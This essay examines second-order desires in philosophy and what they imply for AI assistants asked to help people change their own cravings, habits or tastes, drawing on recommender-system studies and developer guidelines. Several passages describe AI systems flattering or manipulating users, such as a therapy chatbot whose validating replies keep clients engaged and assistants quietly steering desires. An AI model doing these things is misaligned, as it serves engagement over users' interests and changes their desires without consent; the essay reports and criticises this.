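# When People Ask AI to Change What They Want: Second-Order Desires and Assisted Preference Change

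## First-order and second-order desires, and the requests built on them

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to help them change their own habits and tastes, with requests like "help me stop smoking", "stop me scrolling at night" and "help me like vegetables". In most other requests, such as those for a recipe or a train time, people take what they want as settled and ask for help getting it. The smoker, however, would rather not want cigarettes, and the man who dislikes vegetables wishes he wanted to eat them.

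In philosophy, a first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action, such as wanting a cigarette or the next video. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. AI researchers usually call its counterpart a meta-preference. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which one wants a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. At eleven at night, the scroller wants both to sleep and to keep watching. If she wants her desire to sleep to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition.

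### Frankfurt's addicts

The terms "first-order desire" and "second-order desire" come from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He thought only human beings could want to have different preferences and purposes, and that this ability, rather than reasoning, set persons apart from other creatures. Other animals also want things, and some even seem to deliberate.

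Frankfurt uses "will" narrowly to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move them if they acted. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would treat them better if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't. He therefore has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him does have a second-order volition. Frankfurt adds that, logically, this man can want the desire to move him only if he already has it, whereas the physician need not yet have any desire for the drug.

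The vegetable request falls between these two cases. The man making it probably already wants to eat vegetables, dutifully, for his health, and he may want that desire to determine what he eats at dinner. But he is asking for an appetite he doesn't have. Unlike the physician, he would be happy to act on it once he got it.

The best-known part of the paper is its example of three addicts, who all have the same physiological addiction and a craving they cannot resist.

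- The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of against it, and loses every time. He wants the drug and he wants to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. That is why he can say, without talking nonsense, that the force moving him is not his own.
- The wanton may feel exactly the same conflict, and he may reason cleverly about how to get hold of the drug. It never occurs to him to ask whether he wants this craving to move him, so he has no stake in which desire wins. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults act this way some of the time.
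- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to bring it back. Frankfurt's verdict on him is that his will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but that he still takes the drug freely, because this is the will he wants.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, saw Frankfurt's interest shift from which desires a person owns, for the purposes of moral appraisal, towards an ideal of psychic health.

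A smoker who asks for help looks most like the unwilling addict, although real cravings are usually less absolute than that addict's. A wanton would not ask to have his will changed, and a willing addict might ask for help keeping his craving. People don't fit these types neatly, because Frankfurt allows as much room for ambivalence, conflict and self-deception in second-order desires as in first-order ones. He also says that a person can form a second-order volition capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. A request for help to stop smoking might come from years of regret or from one bad cough. A standard question about the theory, which appears in lecture notes from Pomona College, is whether the higher-order wish is always what someone really wants. The answer bears on whether an assistant may act on that wish.

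### Disliking a taste, wanting another, and minding how it changes

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply Frankfurt's general idea about persons to recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or products to show someone. They classify preferences by both what a person likes and how the person feels about liking it. The table uses their names for the categories, with examples added.

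| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure: enjoys running and is glad to | Righteous hatred: finds tobacco disgusting and is glad to |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure: enjoys scrolling in bed and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: dislikes vegetables and wishes he didn't |

The unwilling addict belongs roughly in the guilty-pleasure cell and the willing addict under righteous pleasure. The wanton has no cell because he has no attitude to his own desires. A designer who uses the table would do well to add a row for "no view either way", since many people have no view about many of their tastes.

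Ashton and Franklin warn against reading every guilty pleasure as a request for change. Someone can be a bit embarrassed by the television they enjoy and have no wish to stop enjoying it. So they separate a person's attitude towards a present taste from a conative preference, their term for what the person wants their tastes to be in future. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender would harm him by pushing his tastes against that wish, or by serving him only what he already likes, which could trap him in a preference he wants to leave.

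People also care about how their preferences change, and a preference about this is called a preference-change preference. The mushroom-hater might welcome a run of good recipes but resent a feed that quietly filled up with happy mushroom-eaters, even if both left him with the same taste. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate requirement, because a person can end up with the preference they wanted through a process they did not understand or would have refused. An assistant therefore has to find out which methods a person accepts as well as which result they want.

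### The craving, the behaviour and the options within reach

"Change what I want" is still too vague to act on, because a desire has several effects and one can change without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, she feels an urge when she has none, and she keeps thinking about it. Someone could stop Nora from making tea without changing her urge or her thoughts.

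Franklin and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which preference and behaviour influence each other, so acting in a certain way can produce a new liking. Both also depend on capability, meaning a person's physical and mental skills, and on choice architecture, the physical and social surroundings in which people choose. Someone designing an assistant could use the diagram to separate three things that a person may want changed.

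The craving is the pull a person feels towards something, or doesn't feel, as with vegetables. The behaviour is what the person does. The options within reach are what the surroundings make easy or hard to do, such as smoking the cigarettes in the drawer or checking the phone on the bedside table.

Someone who asks for help liking vegetables is asking to change a desire. If he forces down broccoli every night for a year and still hates it as much as he did at the start, he has changed his behaviour but hasn't got what he asked for.

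"Help me stop smoking" is literally a request about behaviour. Many smokers would also love to lose the craving, but someone who never smokes again has stopped smoking even if she still misses it. In Frankfurt's terms, her second-order volition is satisfied because her desire to refrain is the one that moves her. If she also has a second-order desire not to want cigarettes at all, that desire remains unsatisfied.

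Someone who asks an AI to "stop me scrolling at night" is mostly asking for an external barrier that limits her options. She may not object to the craving itself, and she may be happy to scroll at lunchtime. An assistant that tried to make videos dull to her would be changing a desire she never asked it to change.

These readings are only defaults, and one target can serve another. The smoker may clear out the drawer to change her behaviour, hoping that the craving will fade once the behaviour stops. She has some reason to hope so, because behaviour and craving can influence each other, as the bidirectional arrow in the diagram shows. It still matters which of the three targets is the goal and which is only a means, since the person may drop the means and keep the goal.

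### Why clicks and choices cannot show endorsement

Endorsement, a person's considered approval of a desire, distinguishes a righteous pleasure from a guilty one. A system that learns only from behaviour cannot observe endorsement directly. Economists call a choice a revealed preference, on the assumption that it shows what the chooser prefers. Frankfurt's three addicts complicate that assumption. All three keep taking the drug, and their purchase records could be identical even though one hates his habit, one loves it and one has never thought about it.

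Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that nobody who merely watches a smoker light up can tell whether she is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. He then lists six possible explanations for why a user skips one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. The recommender records the same twelve seconds for all six, including that she enjoyed the video, that it caught her eye though she thought it a waste of time, that she hated it, and that her spouse was talking to her.

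Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot infer both an agent's preferences and its level of rationality from observation alone, however much data they have. The observer must also make normative assumptions. For example, the same daily smoking could come from a rational person who likes smoking or from a person who wants to quit and reliably fails.

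Companies that don't put profit first can cause this trouble too. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan start from a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. They model a platform whose only goal is its users' good. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q, and the item hooks the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the impulsive side carries on regardless. The thoughtful side would therefore choose 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive side adds another p/(1 − p) after that.

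To illustrate the problem, suppose that a wanted video is worth 3 to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and each video takes away sleep worth 1.

| | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A (p = 0.5) | 28 | 1 | 29 | +55 |
| User B (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | +1 |

A platform that measures session length can't tell users A and B apart. If it makes its videos slightly more gripping, so that p rises to 0.96 for user B, B's expected session grows to 34 videos and its net value drops to −4. In the model, B's thoughtful side foresees this and stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some people use an app heavily until the day they delete it. Their model needs the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires, so they treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the real ones.

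Real feeds respond when behaviour changes. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, researchers copied an account with a history of watching cooking videos onto several devices. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed where the account kept watching these videos, and 16% where it signalled disinterest through behaviour alone. This helps someone who can already stop watching, but a person who asks for help because she can't stop gives the app the same signals as the account that kept watching.

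Chatbots can have the same weakness. Developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each answer a score r and sets the chance of someone picking A over B at e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) points out that this approach assumes people's choices are consistent with their true interests. His example is a therapy chatbot whose validating replies keep a client talking but delay progress.

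Shirali also works out how a user could correct such a system through behaviour alone. If tempting content keeps her engaged for ten minutes and content she values keeps her engaged for four, she has to turn down the tempting content more than 60% of the time before an engagement-maximising algorithm gains by offering her the content she values. Each refusal means giving something up now for a later benefit, and users who don't look far enough ahead never manage it. In his model, a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click that brings no reward, makes the task much easier.

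So behaviour that a person directs at their own later behaviour is informative. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered people phone time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and still had them in the final weeks. That is hard to explain if they endorsed all their scrolling.

The obvious remedy is to ask people, which a conversational assistant can do far more easily than a video feed, but their answers will often disagree with their clicks. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks, and for about 23% of them, the category they clicked most was missing from their stated interests. This gap does not show which preference the reader would endorse. A reader who never listed celebrity news may be ashamed of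 it, or may just not have thought of it. People also misjudge their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency had no predictive power. One explanation the study offers is that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid hard thinking. Someone explaining why they want to quit smoking may also give the reason that sounds most respectable.

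## Does a wish to change give an assistant permission to help?

The smoker who asks an assistant for help has two desires that pull against each other, so an assistant that helps her quit takes sides inside one person. The usual defence is that it takes her side. Written out, the defence runs like this:

1. She wants not to want cigarettes.
2. When that second-order desire conflicts with her craving, the second-order desire speaks for her. It counts as her own position, and the craving doesn't.
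3. Help that serves a person's own position respects her autonomy, meaning her right to run her own life.
4. An assistant may give help that respects a person's autonomy.

If all four hold, the assistant may help her quit.

A smoker who asks an assistant to help her quit consents to that help, and consent is enough when someone asks for a recipe. But an hour later she may ask for the nearest shop that sells cigarettes, and she consents to that as well. Consent alone therefore doesn't show which request has the better claim to be hers. The argument from second-order desires is supposed to explain why the request to quit does. It depends mostly on the claim that her second-order desire represents what she herself wants, which is the claim philosophers have criticized most strongly.

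### Why should a desire about a desire count for more?

The American philosopher Gary Watson pointed out in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is still a desire. If the smoker craves a cigarette and also wants to be rid of the craving, she has one more competing desire, and nothing yet explains why that one should win. Watson used Frankfurt's example of the wanton, the addict who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Somebody could be just as indifferent to his second-order desires. If he notices a wish to be free of the drug but doesn't care whether that wish wins, it is no more his than the craving is.

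One could also require the smoker to have a third-order desire, meaning that she wants to have the wish to be rid of her craving. But the same question comes up about the third-order desire, and then about a fourth. Stopping at any particular level looks arbitrary, and people don't have desires at every higher level.

Frankfurt answered the regress objection in three ways over about twenty years. In his 1971 paper, he already held that a person can identify decisively with a desire. Someone who commits herself without doubt to the wish to quit settles the matter at every higher level at once, because she has no further question to ask. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment can end the regress, it could do so just as well at the first level, which would make higher-order desires unnecessary to the account.

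Frankfurt's 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness" compares the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked her addition twice can stop without being arbitrary if she stops because she expects another check to give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop questioning her desires once she believes that more thought would reveal no conflict. She is then wholehearted. Brown quotes Frankfurt's claim that a person who makes such a decision "constitutes himself", so the decision itself helps make the desire his.

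The comparison with the sum is helpful, but repeated checks of a sum agree because the figures have a correct total. For the smoker's reflection to settle on quitting for a similar reason, it must keep confirming something, such as the fact that smoking is ruining her lungs. Her reasons for the wish therefore matter more than whether it is a second-order desire.

By 1992, in "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt relied on satisfaction to stop the regress. A person is satisfied with a desire when she isn't restless about it and has no tendency to try to change it. Satisfaction isn't another desire, so it doesn't need a higher desire to approve it. The philosopher Michael Bratman replied that a person can lack any urge to change because she is depressed or worn out. A man who gave up on himself years ago may be satisfied in this sense with his desire to drink heavily.

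The same gap appears in AI research in a more practical form. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, imagine an assistant built on what they call the economic model, in which a person ranks possible lives and the assistant learns the ranking and helps satisfy it. Their example is Sherlock, an addict who keeps using a drug against his own judgement. Some theorists would describe this as a conflict between his first-order and second-order preferences. Sparks and Wright point out that the model treats it only as an inconsistency, which the assistant could resolve equally well by helping Sherlock lose his taste for the drug or by helping him lose his wish to be rid of that taste.

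That sounds perverse for Sherlock, but it isn't always. If someone is embarrassed by the television she enjoys, the kindest thing may well be to help her get over the embarrassment. So an assistant can't choose which desire to change just by asking which is first-order and which is second-order.

### Resting authority on values

Watson's own answer was that valuing something differs from wanting it. He distinguished a person's valuational system, the considerations from which she judges what is worth doing, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. She acts freely when the two agree. For example, a parent may feel a sudden urge to drown a screaming baby in the bath. The urge is a real desire, but the parent sees no value at all in acting on it.

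Watson also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people make up their minds. They usually ask what to do, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. The smoker judges that seeing her grandchildren grow up is worth more than smoking, so she wants the craving gone. Her second-order desire results from her values and gets its authority from them.

Under Frankfurt's early view, an assistant would only need to know that she wants the craving gone, but under Watson's it would need to know why. Watson's view also explains Sherlock's case. If he judges that the drug isn't worth taking, the assistant has a reason to help change his taste for it and leave his judgement alone.

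Watson admitted in 1987 that people's values don't explain everything they do willingly. People sometimes commit fully to something because it is fun, even though they don't judge it best, and we wouldn't say they were acting against themselves. Similarly, someone who makes a small request, such as for help learning to enjoy mushrooms, doesn't need to justify it with a theory of the good life.

Sparks and Wright consider whether the values themselves should be good ones, drawing on Aristotle, for whom reasoning well includes having worthwhile ends. Their miser, Ebenezer, consistently works tirelessly for money and neglects everyone he knows. Watson's view gives no grounds for criticizing Ebenezer as long as he really does value money. An Aristotelian assistant would take his true aim to be wealth in a richer sense, meaning the right amount of money, handled well within a good life. Sparks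 and Wright concede that Ebenezer then no longer seems central to a task that was meant to be about him. They reply that he should perhaps have full authority over how the assistant interprets his aims, but that this doesn't imply full authority over how it assists him.

That distinction is useful well beyond the case of misers. An assistant can accept that a person really wants something, and that the desire is their own, and still decline to help fulfill it.

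### Experiments on the "true self"

Much of the appeal of Frankfurt's picture comes from his example of the unwilling addict. Most people who hear it feel that the addict's craving isn't really him. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), argues that they feel this for reasons unrelated to second-order desires.

Knobe starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people judge that the craving isn't part of her true self. Then he reverses the case. Sandra now has a visceral aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. She is again rejecting one of her own first-order attitudes, yet people tend to say that the aversion is the real Sandra. They wouldn't say this if their judgment depended only on which attitude she rejects. On Knobe's reading of the research, observers assume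 that a person's true self draws her towards what the observers themselves consider good.

The psychologist George Newman, with Paul Bloom and Knobe, published three studies of this in 2014 under the title "Value Judgments and the True Self". In one, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed from bad to good or from good to bad, and said how far the new behaviour came from the person's true self. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

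Another of the studies described a man whose beliefs conflicted with his feelings. Some participants read about Mark, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Others read about a Mark who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberal and conservative participants disagreed about whether the belief or the feeling reflected Mark's true self, and each group leaned towards whichever matched its own morals. Later work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as in the United States, and even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

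Heroin is a loaded example, so Knobe adds a neutral one. Sandra, a student, keeps staying up at night to read about subject A. Whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she ought to concentrate on subject B, and she wants to stop wanting to study A. Knobe reports that most people identify her true self with her unreflective desire to study A, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's account predicts. His post is a short summary without figures, so it doesn't show how large that majority is or how much it depends on the wording of the example.

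Findings like these can't show that second-order desires lack authority, because where observers locate someone's true self is a separate question from who gets to decide what she studies. Many people who think that A is the real Sandra would still say that a tutor should help her with B if she asks, since it's her degree.

The experiments weaken the evidence that second-order desires represent what a person really wants. That evidence comes partly from our intuitions about addicts, and if we have those intuitions because heroin is bad, they are little evidence that the order of a desire matters. The reversed case is also a counterexample even without survey data. Sandra sincerely wants to lose her aversion to heroin, but it would be terrible for an assistant to help her do it.

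Designers and evaluators are observers too, so a rater who scores an assistant for "respecting the user's autonomy" may be scoring whether it took the side the rater prefers. A fairly easy way to check is to write pairs of requests with the same structure but opposite content, such as one from a vegetarian who wants to stop craving meat and one from a former vegetarian who wants to stop being disgusted by it. If the ratings differ, the raters should be able to explain why without mentioning autonomy.

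### Three harder requests

**Someone with anorexia asks for help to stop feeling hungry.** Her request resembles the smoker's. She has a bodily craving and wants to be rid of it, perhaps wholeheartedly. She may even pass Watson's test, because thinness can be what she values most. In a 2003 study, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young patients with anorexia and found that patients could understand their illness and reason well about treatment while ranking thinness above nearly everything, in some cases above staying alive. They suggested that the disorder itself can change what a person values.

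An assistant shouldn't help a woman with an eating disorder suppress her hunger, for two separate reasons. Her hunger is protecting her from serious harm, which would be a reason to refuse however she came to want it gone. There is also reason to doubt that the wish reflects what she really wants, since starvation affects mood and thinking, including the thinking that produces the wish. The assistant can take the distress behind her request seriously and help her reach people who treat eating disorders.

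If a gay man asks an assistant to help him become straight, the plainest reason to refuse is that nobody knows how to do it. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. An assistant that offered him a programme would be misleading him.

Even if a method worked, many people would still hesitate. Their reason would have to be a view about where his wish came from, or a view that his attraction is fine as it is. The Mark study is a warning about how easily somebody can present the second view as the first. The symmetry that Sparks and Wright noticed also stops looking absurd here. If his attraction conflicts with his wish not to have it, the wish may be the thing to work on.

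**An employee on a year's posting abroad asks for help to stop missing her family.** Missing them doesn't put her in danger or draw the disapproval that heroin use does. But her wish may conflict with her own values. She wants the feeling gone so that she can finish the contract, yet if asked, she would say her family matters more. Missing people is part of caring about them, so on Watson's view, the feeling she wants to lose is closer to her values than her second-order desire to lose it.

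That doesn't mean the assistant should refuse. She may only want to stop crying at her desk, and the assistant can help with that by suggesting fixed times for calls home or a way to get through the evenings. Helping her care less would be different, but the assistant shouldn't rule out that she has good reasons for wanting distance from this particular family.

### Shame, pressure and the charge of paternalism

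As the gay man's request shows, some people wish they had different desires because they have absorbed other people's contempt for the ones they have. If a wish exists only for that reason, it expresses that contempt, even if it is strong, sincere and long-standing. An assistant that helps fulfil such a second-order desire is serving the people whose contempt produced it.

The argument has considerable merit, and Watson had already noticed the phenomenon. He described a man who was raised to think divorce is always wrong and who still recoils from it, although he no longer sees any reason to stay in his marriage. His recoil feels like conscience, but it doesn't reflect his current judgment. A person can be as estranged from attitudes he was raised with as from a craving. Brown gives the milder example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, deep down, wants to be a painter.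 She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

The reply is that all this is still paternalism, however polite. Nearly every second-order desire has social origins. Smokers want to quit partly because other people have made smoking embarrassing, and no one asks whether their wish is authentic before helping them. The lawyer in Brown's example may discover her wish to paint only because a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Brown doesn't think this makes the wish less hers, since people learn who they are largely through what others ask and tell them. So an assistant that questions the origins of only some wishes is choosing which ones to doubt, and the experiments suggest that it will doubt those its makers dislike. A devout man who wants his desires to fit his faith could fairly complain that the assistant treats his religion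 as a sign that something is wrong with him.

The complaint is fair, so social origin can't be the test. A better test is whether the person has reasons for the wish besides other people's disapproval. Most smokers would still want to quit if nobody minded their smoking, because of their lungs and the money. But some men who want to be straight would lose the wish immediately if their family and everyone else they knew were happy for them to be gay. The philosopher John Christman proposed a related test in 1991, under which a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted the way it developed had she paid attention to the process, and if nothing is stopping her from reflecting on it clearly.

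Neither test lets the assistant decide whether a wish is the person's own, because the person answers the question. Some people will say they would still want the change. The devout man may say that his neighbours have nothing to do with it and that he wants to live as he believes God asks. An assistant then has no good reason to call the wish someone else's. It still can't offer him a change of orientation, because no method is known to produce one. It should tell him so plainly, without pretending to doubt his sincerity, and it can help him think about how to live with both his faith and his attraction.

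How far the assistant acts on its doubts also matters. Paternalism in the full sense means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Asking one question isn't interference, and declining to help leaves the person free to look elsewhere, though declining is more serious when the assistant is the only one they dare to ask. Quietly steering the person towards self-acceptance while claiming to help with their request would be much worse than either, because it tries to change their desires without their agreement.

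### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Developers have to turn these arguments into instructions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's preferences can't serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change and conflict from one context to another. They propose that developers aim instead for the standards of a good assistant, agreed on by the people affected, much as there are standards for a good nurse or lawyer. The two best-known sets of written rules for assistants look like early attempts at such standards.

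Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Three passages apply directly to people's requests for help changing what they want.

Anthropic accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and that's fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. By this standard, a smoker may rely on an assistant every evening for months if she would approve of that on reflection, but the same habit becomes a problem if she has said she wants to manage on her own.

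Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their "own life and purview". Claude may voice concerns about how someone wants a job done but should then do it their way. The example given is a bug in code, so the principle has to be stretched somewhat to cover a change in what a person wants. Anthropic also limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

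Claude should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without paternalism. For guidance on this, Anthropic refers Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery, manipulation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Relying on this wisdom is sensible for the anorexia request but less reliable for the gay man's, because accumulated wisdom about homosexuality was wrong for a very long time.

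The phrase about endorsing on reflection refers to a reflective preference, which is what a person favours after considering their desires, reasons and circumstances. A second-order desire that someone reports today is evidence of that preference, but it can be misleading. In these passages, Anthropic applies the phrase to reliance and doesn't make it a general rule for requests to change one's desires. Claude also has to guess what the person would endorse on reflection, and a bad guess could lead it to override them on the mistaken assumption that it was deferring to them.

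The constitution also covers companies that build products on Claude. Anthropic lets them restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. This rule applies if the homesick employee's employer runs the assistant and has told it to loosen staff's ties to home.

OpenAI's counterpart for the models that run ChatGPT is the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, discussed users who plan something legal that harms only themselves. The assistant was to balance their wellbeing against their autonomy, and generally to respect their autonomy while giving them the facts about the risks. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), calls human safety and human rights paramount and uses a chain of command to settle conflicts between instructions. Its section on real-world ties discourages language that could feed isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's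 *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, presents the user's benefit as the aim, ahead of revenue or time on the site that does the user no good.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern relational interactions with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the model can do, along with some small edits. The list includes no change to how the Spec treats adults' reliance or autonomy.

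Anthropic and OpenAI both reject engagement for its own sake, and both worry about users who come to depend on the assistant emotionally. They differ more in how they approach reliance. Anthropic asks what the person would endorse, while OpenAI's section on real-world ties names particular outcomes to avoid. If the homesick employee said, after thinking it over, that she was happy to talk to the assistant every night instead of ringing home, Anthropic's test for reliance might allow it, although the concern for her other sources of support would still count against it. Under OpenAI's section, the assistant would have reason to nudge her to ring home whatever she said.

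### A reason that other reasons can defeat

A second-order desire gives an assistant a reason to help mainly because it is evidence of what the person values. People who want to be rid of a desire have usually compared it with something they care about, and they know more about that than anyone else does. So the smoker's request to quit normally deserves more weight than her request for the nearest shop, even though Watson is right that being second-order doesn't by itself give a desire authority. An assistant still needs to be careful, because this evidence can be misleading, and something more important can outweigh it even when it is good.

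Some facts weaken the evidence that a wish to change provides. The wish may come only from shame or pressure, or from an illness that distorts the person's values. It may conflict with something the person cares about more, as the employee's does, or reflect a passing mood. It may also be a manufactured request, meaning that the assistant or its operator induced the wish by means the person would reject. When an assistant suspects any of these, the natural response is to ask the person, who may be able to clear it up in a sentence.

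Other facts can outweigh the wish even when it is really hers. The change may put her in danger, as losing hunger would for someone with anorexia, or it may hurt other people. There may be no known way to achieve it, or she may have refused the only methods that would work. In these cases, asking her again whether she really means it won't help and can be insulting. The assistant should accept that the wish is hers and tell her which part of the request it won't do.

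How hard an assistant should look for such facts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It can give recipes straight away to the man who wants to like mushrooms. If he turns out to have asked only because his girlfriend's friends made fun of him, he has just lost an evening. But the assistant should ask at least one question before helping a person lose their hunger or stop loving someone.

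## Finding out what the person wants and which methods they accept

When someone tells an assistant that she scrolls in bed until 1 a.m. and wants help to stop, the assistant doesn't yet know which nights she means, what bothers her about them, or whether she would welcome or resent having her phone locked at eleven. It can learn most of this in one short conversation that covers the problem first, then the goal, and then methods.

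### The first conversation

The assistant should first find out what she wants to change, and the easiest way is to ask about last night. She got into bed at half past ten, opened the app to unwind, and didn't look at the clock again until one. The assistant can then ask whether she would change how much she wants to watch the videos, how she responds to that desire, or having the phone within reach. She says she doesn't mind liking the videos but does mind being unable to stop.

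The AI next asks why she wants to change the habit. She first says it's bad for her sleep, a reason anyone might give. People often misjudge their own reasons, as did the participants who said they wanted help with their emails because they were urgent, so the AI also asks how last night affected her. She says she was useless in a meeting and snapped at her son.

The assistant should also ask how long she has wanted this and what prompted it. A wish she has had for a year deserves more weight than one that came from a single awful morning. Knowing what prompted the wish helps the assistant check that it didn't give her the idea.

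It is easy to forget to ask what the person gets out of the present habit. For *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 social media users, some of whom scrolled to put off a task or to get away from their problems. One opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had gone. For the woman in the example, half past ten is the first time all day that nobody wants anything from her, and a plan that only takes her phone away would take away that break too. Asking about the habit's benefits sometimes ends the conversation, because the person realises that she likes the habit more than she minds it.

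Last, the assistant asks what she would count as success. She could mean being asleep by midnight, stopping when she had planned to, or losing interest in the videos altogether, and these need different plans.

Research on recommendations offers some support for starting with broad questions and moving to concrete options. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies from a system in scripted conversations. Early on they preferred questions about general qualities, and later they preferred being asked to react to particular items. But the study measured which questions people liked, and people can like a question that doesn't reveal what they want.

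### Four ways to learn a reflective preference

Asking directly is quick, and it works when the person already knows the answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested how often people do. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, people could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. People who asked for examples went on to state a preference in 85% of cases, and those who asked for an explanation did so in 75%. Any written preference counted, however little thought went into it.

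Likewise, the scroller will be able to answer only some questions right away. She knows what time she has to get up, but she may not know whether she could bear a black-and-white screen until she has tried one for an evening. She also can't say whether she'd let an assistant read her screen until someone explains what it records and who can see the records.

AI models can be bad at helping people form such preferences. Saracay and colleagues tested five models with simulated shoppers whose preferences developed in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had every preference from the start, but after five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. The main problem was that the shoppers learned little about what they wanted.

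Structured reflection gives people more help. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what counted as respectful behaviour by a computer character picking apples among other characters' orchards. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the person was using to judge them and suggested others, and the person replied. Each person then labelled 50 more scenes. A model given the whole dialogue predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar model without the reflective part. When nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, the accuracies were 65% and 53%.

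These gains are encouraging, but everyone labelled the scenes after the dialogue. If someone had adopted one of the system's suggestions, a model that had read the suggestion could predict their labels more easily. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the system changing people's views rather than learning them more accurately.

An assistant can also ask for an intention just before a session, while the person is still deciding. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built a desktop assistant that asks users what they are about to do, clarifies the answer with up to two questions, and sends a polite notice when the screen no longer matches the stated intention. In random order, 22 students and job-seekers used this assistant, a simple reminder app and an app that only recorded activity, each for one week. A language model classified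 them as off-task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder app.

This measure is somewhat biased towards the assistant, which used the same sort of judgment to decide when to send its notices. People's own ratings of how well a session had matched their intention were also higher with the assistant (4.44 out of five) than with the reminder (4.23). Writing the intention down also seemed to help by itself, as 17 of the 22 participants said about the simple reminder.

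Choi and colleagues designed the assistant to respect an intention such as "resting while watching YouTube" and to treat work messages as the distraction in that case. That suits the scroller, who may want twenty minutes of videos. But an intention for one evening isn't a reflective preference, because after a very bad day she may fully intend to watch for three hours.

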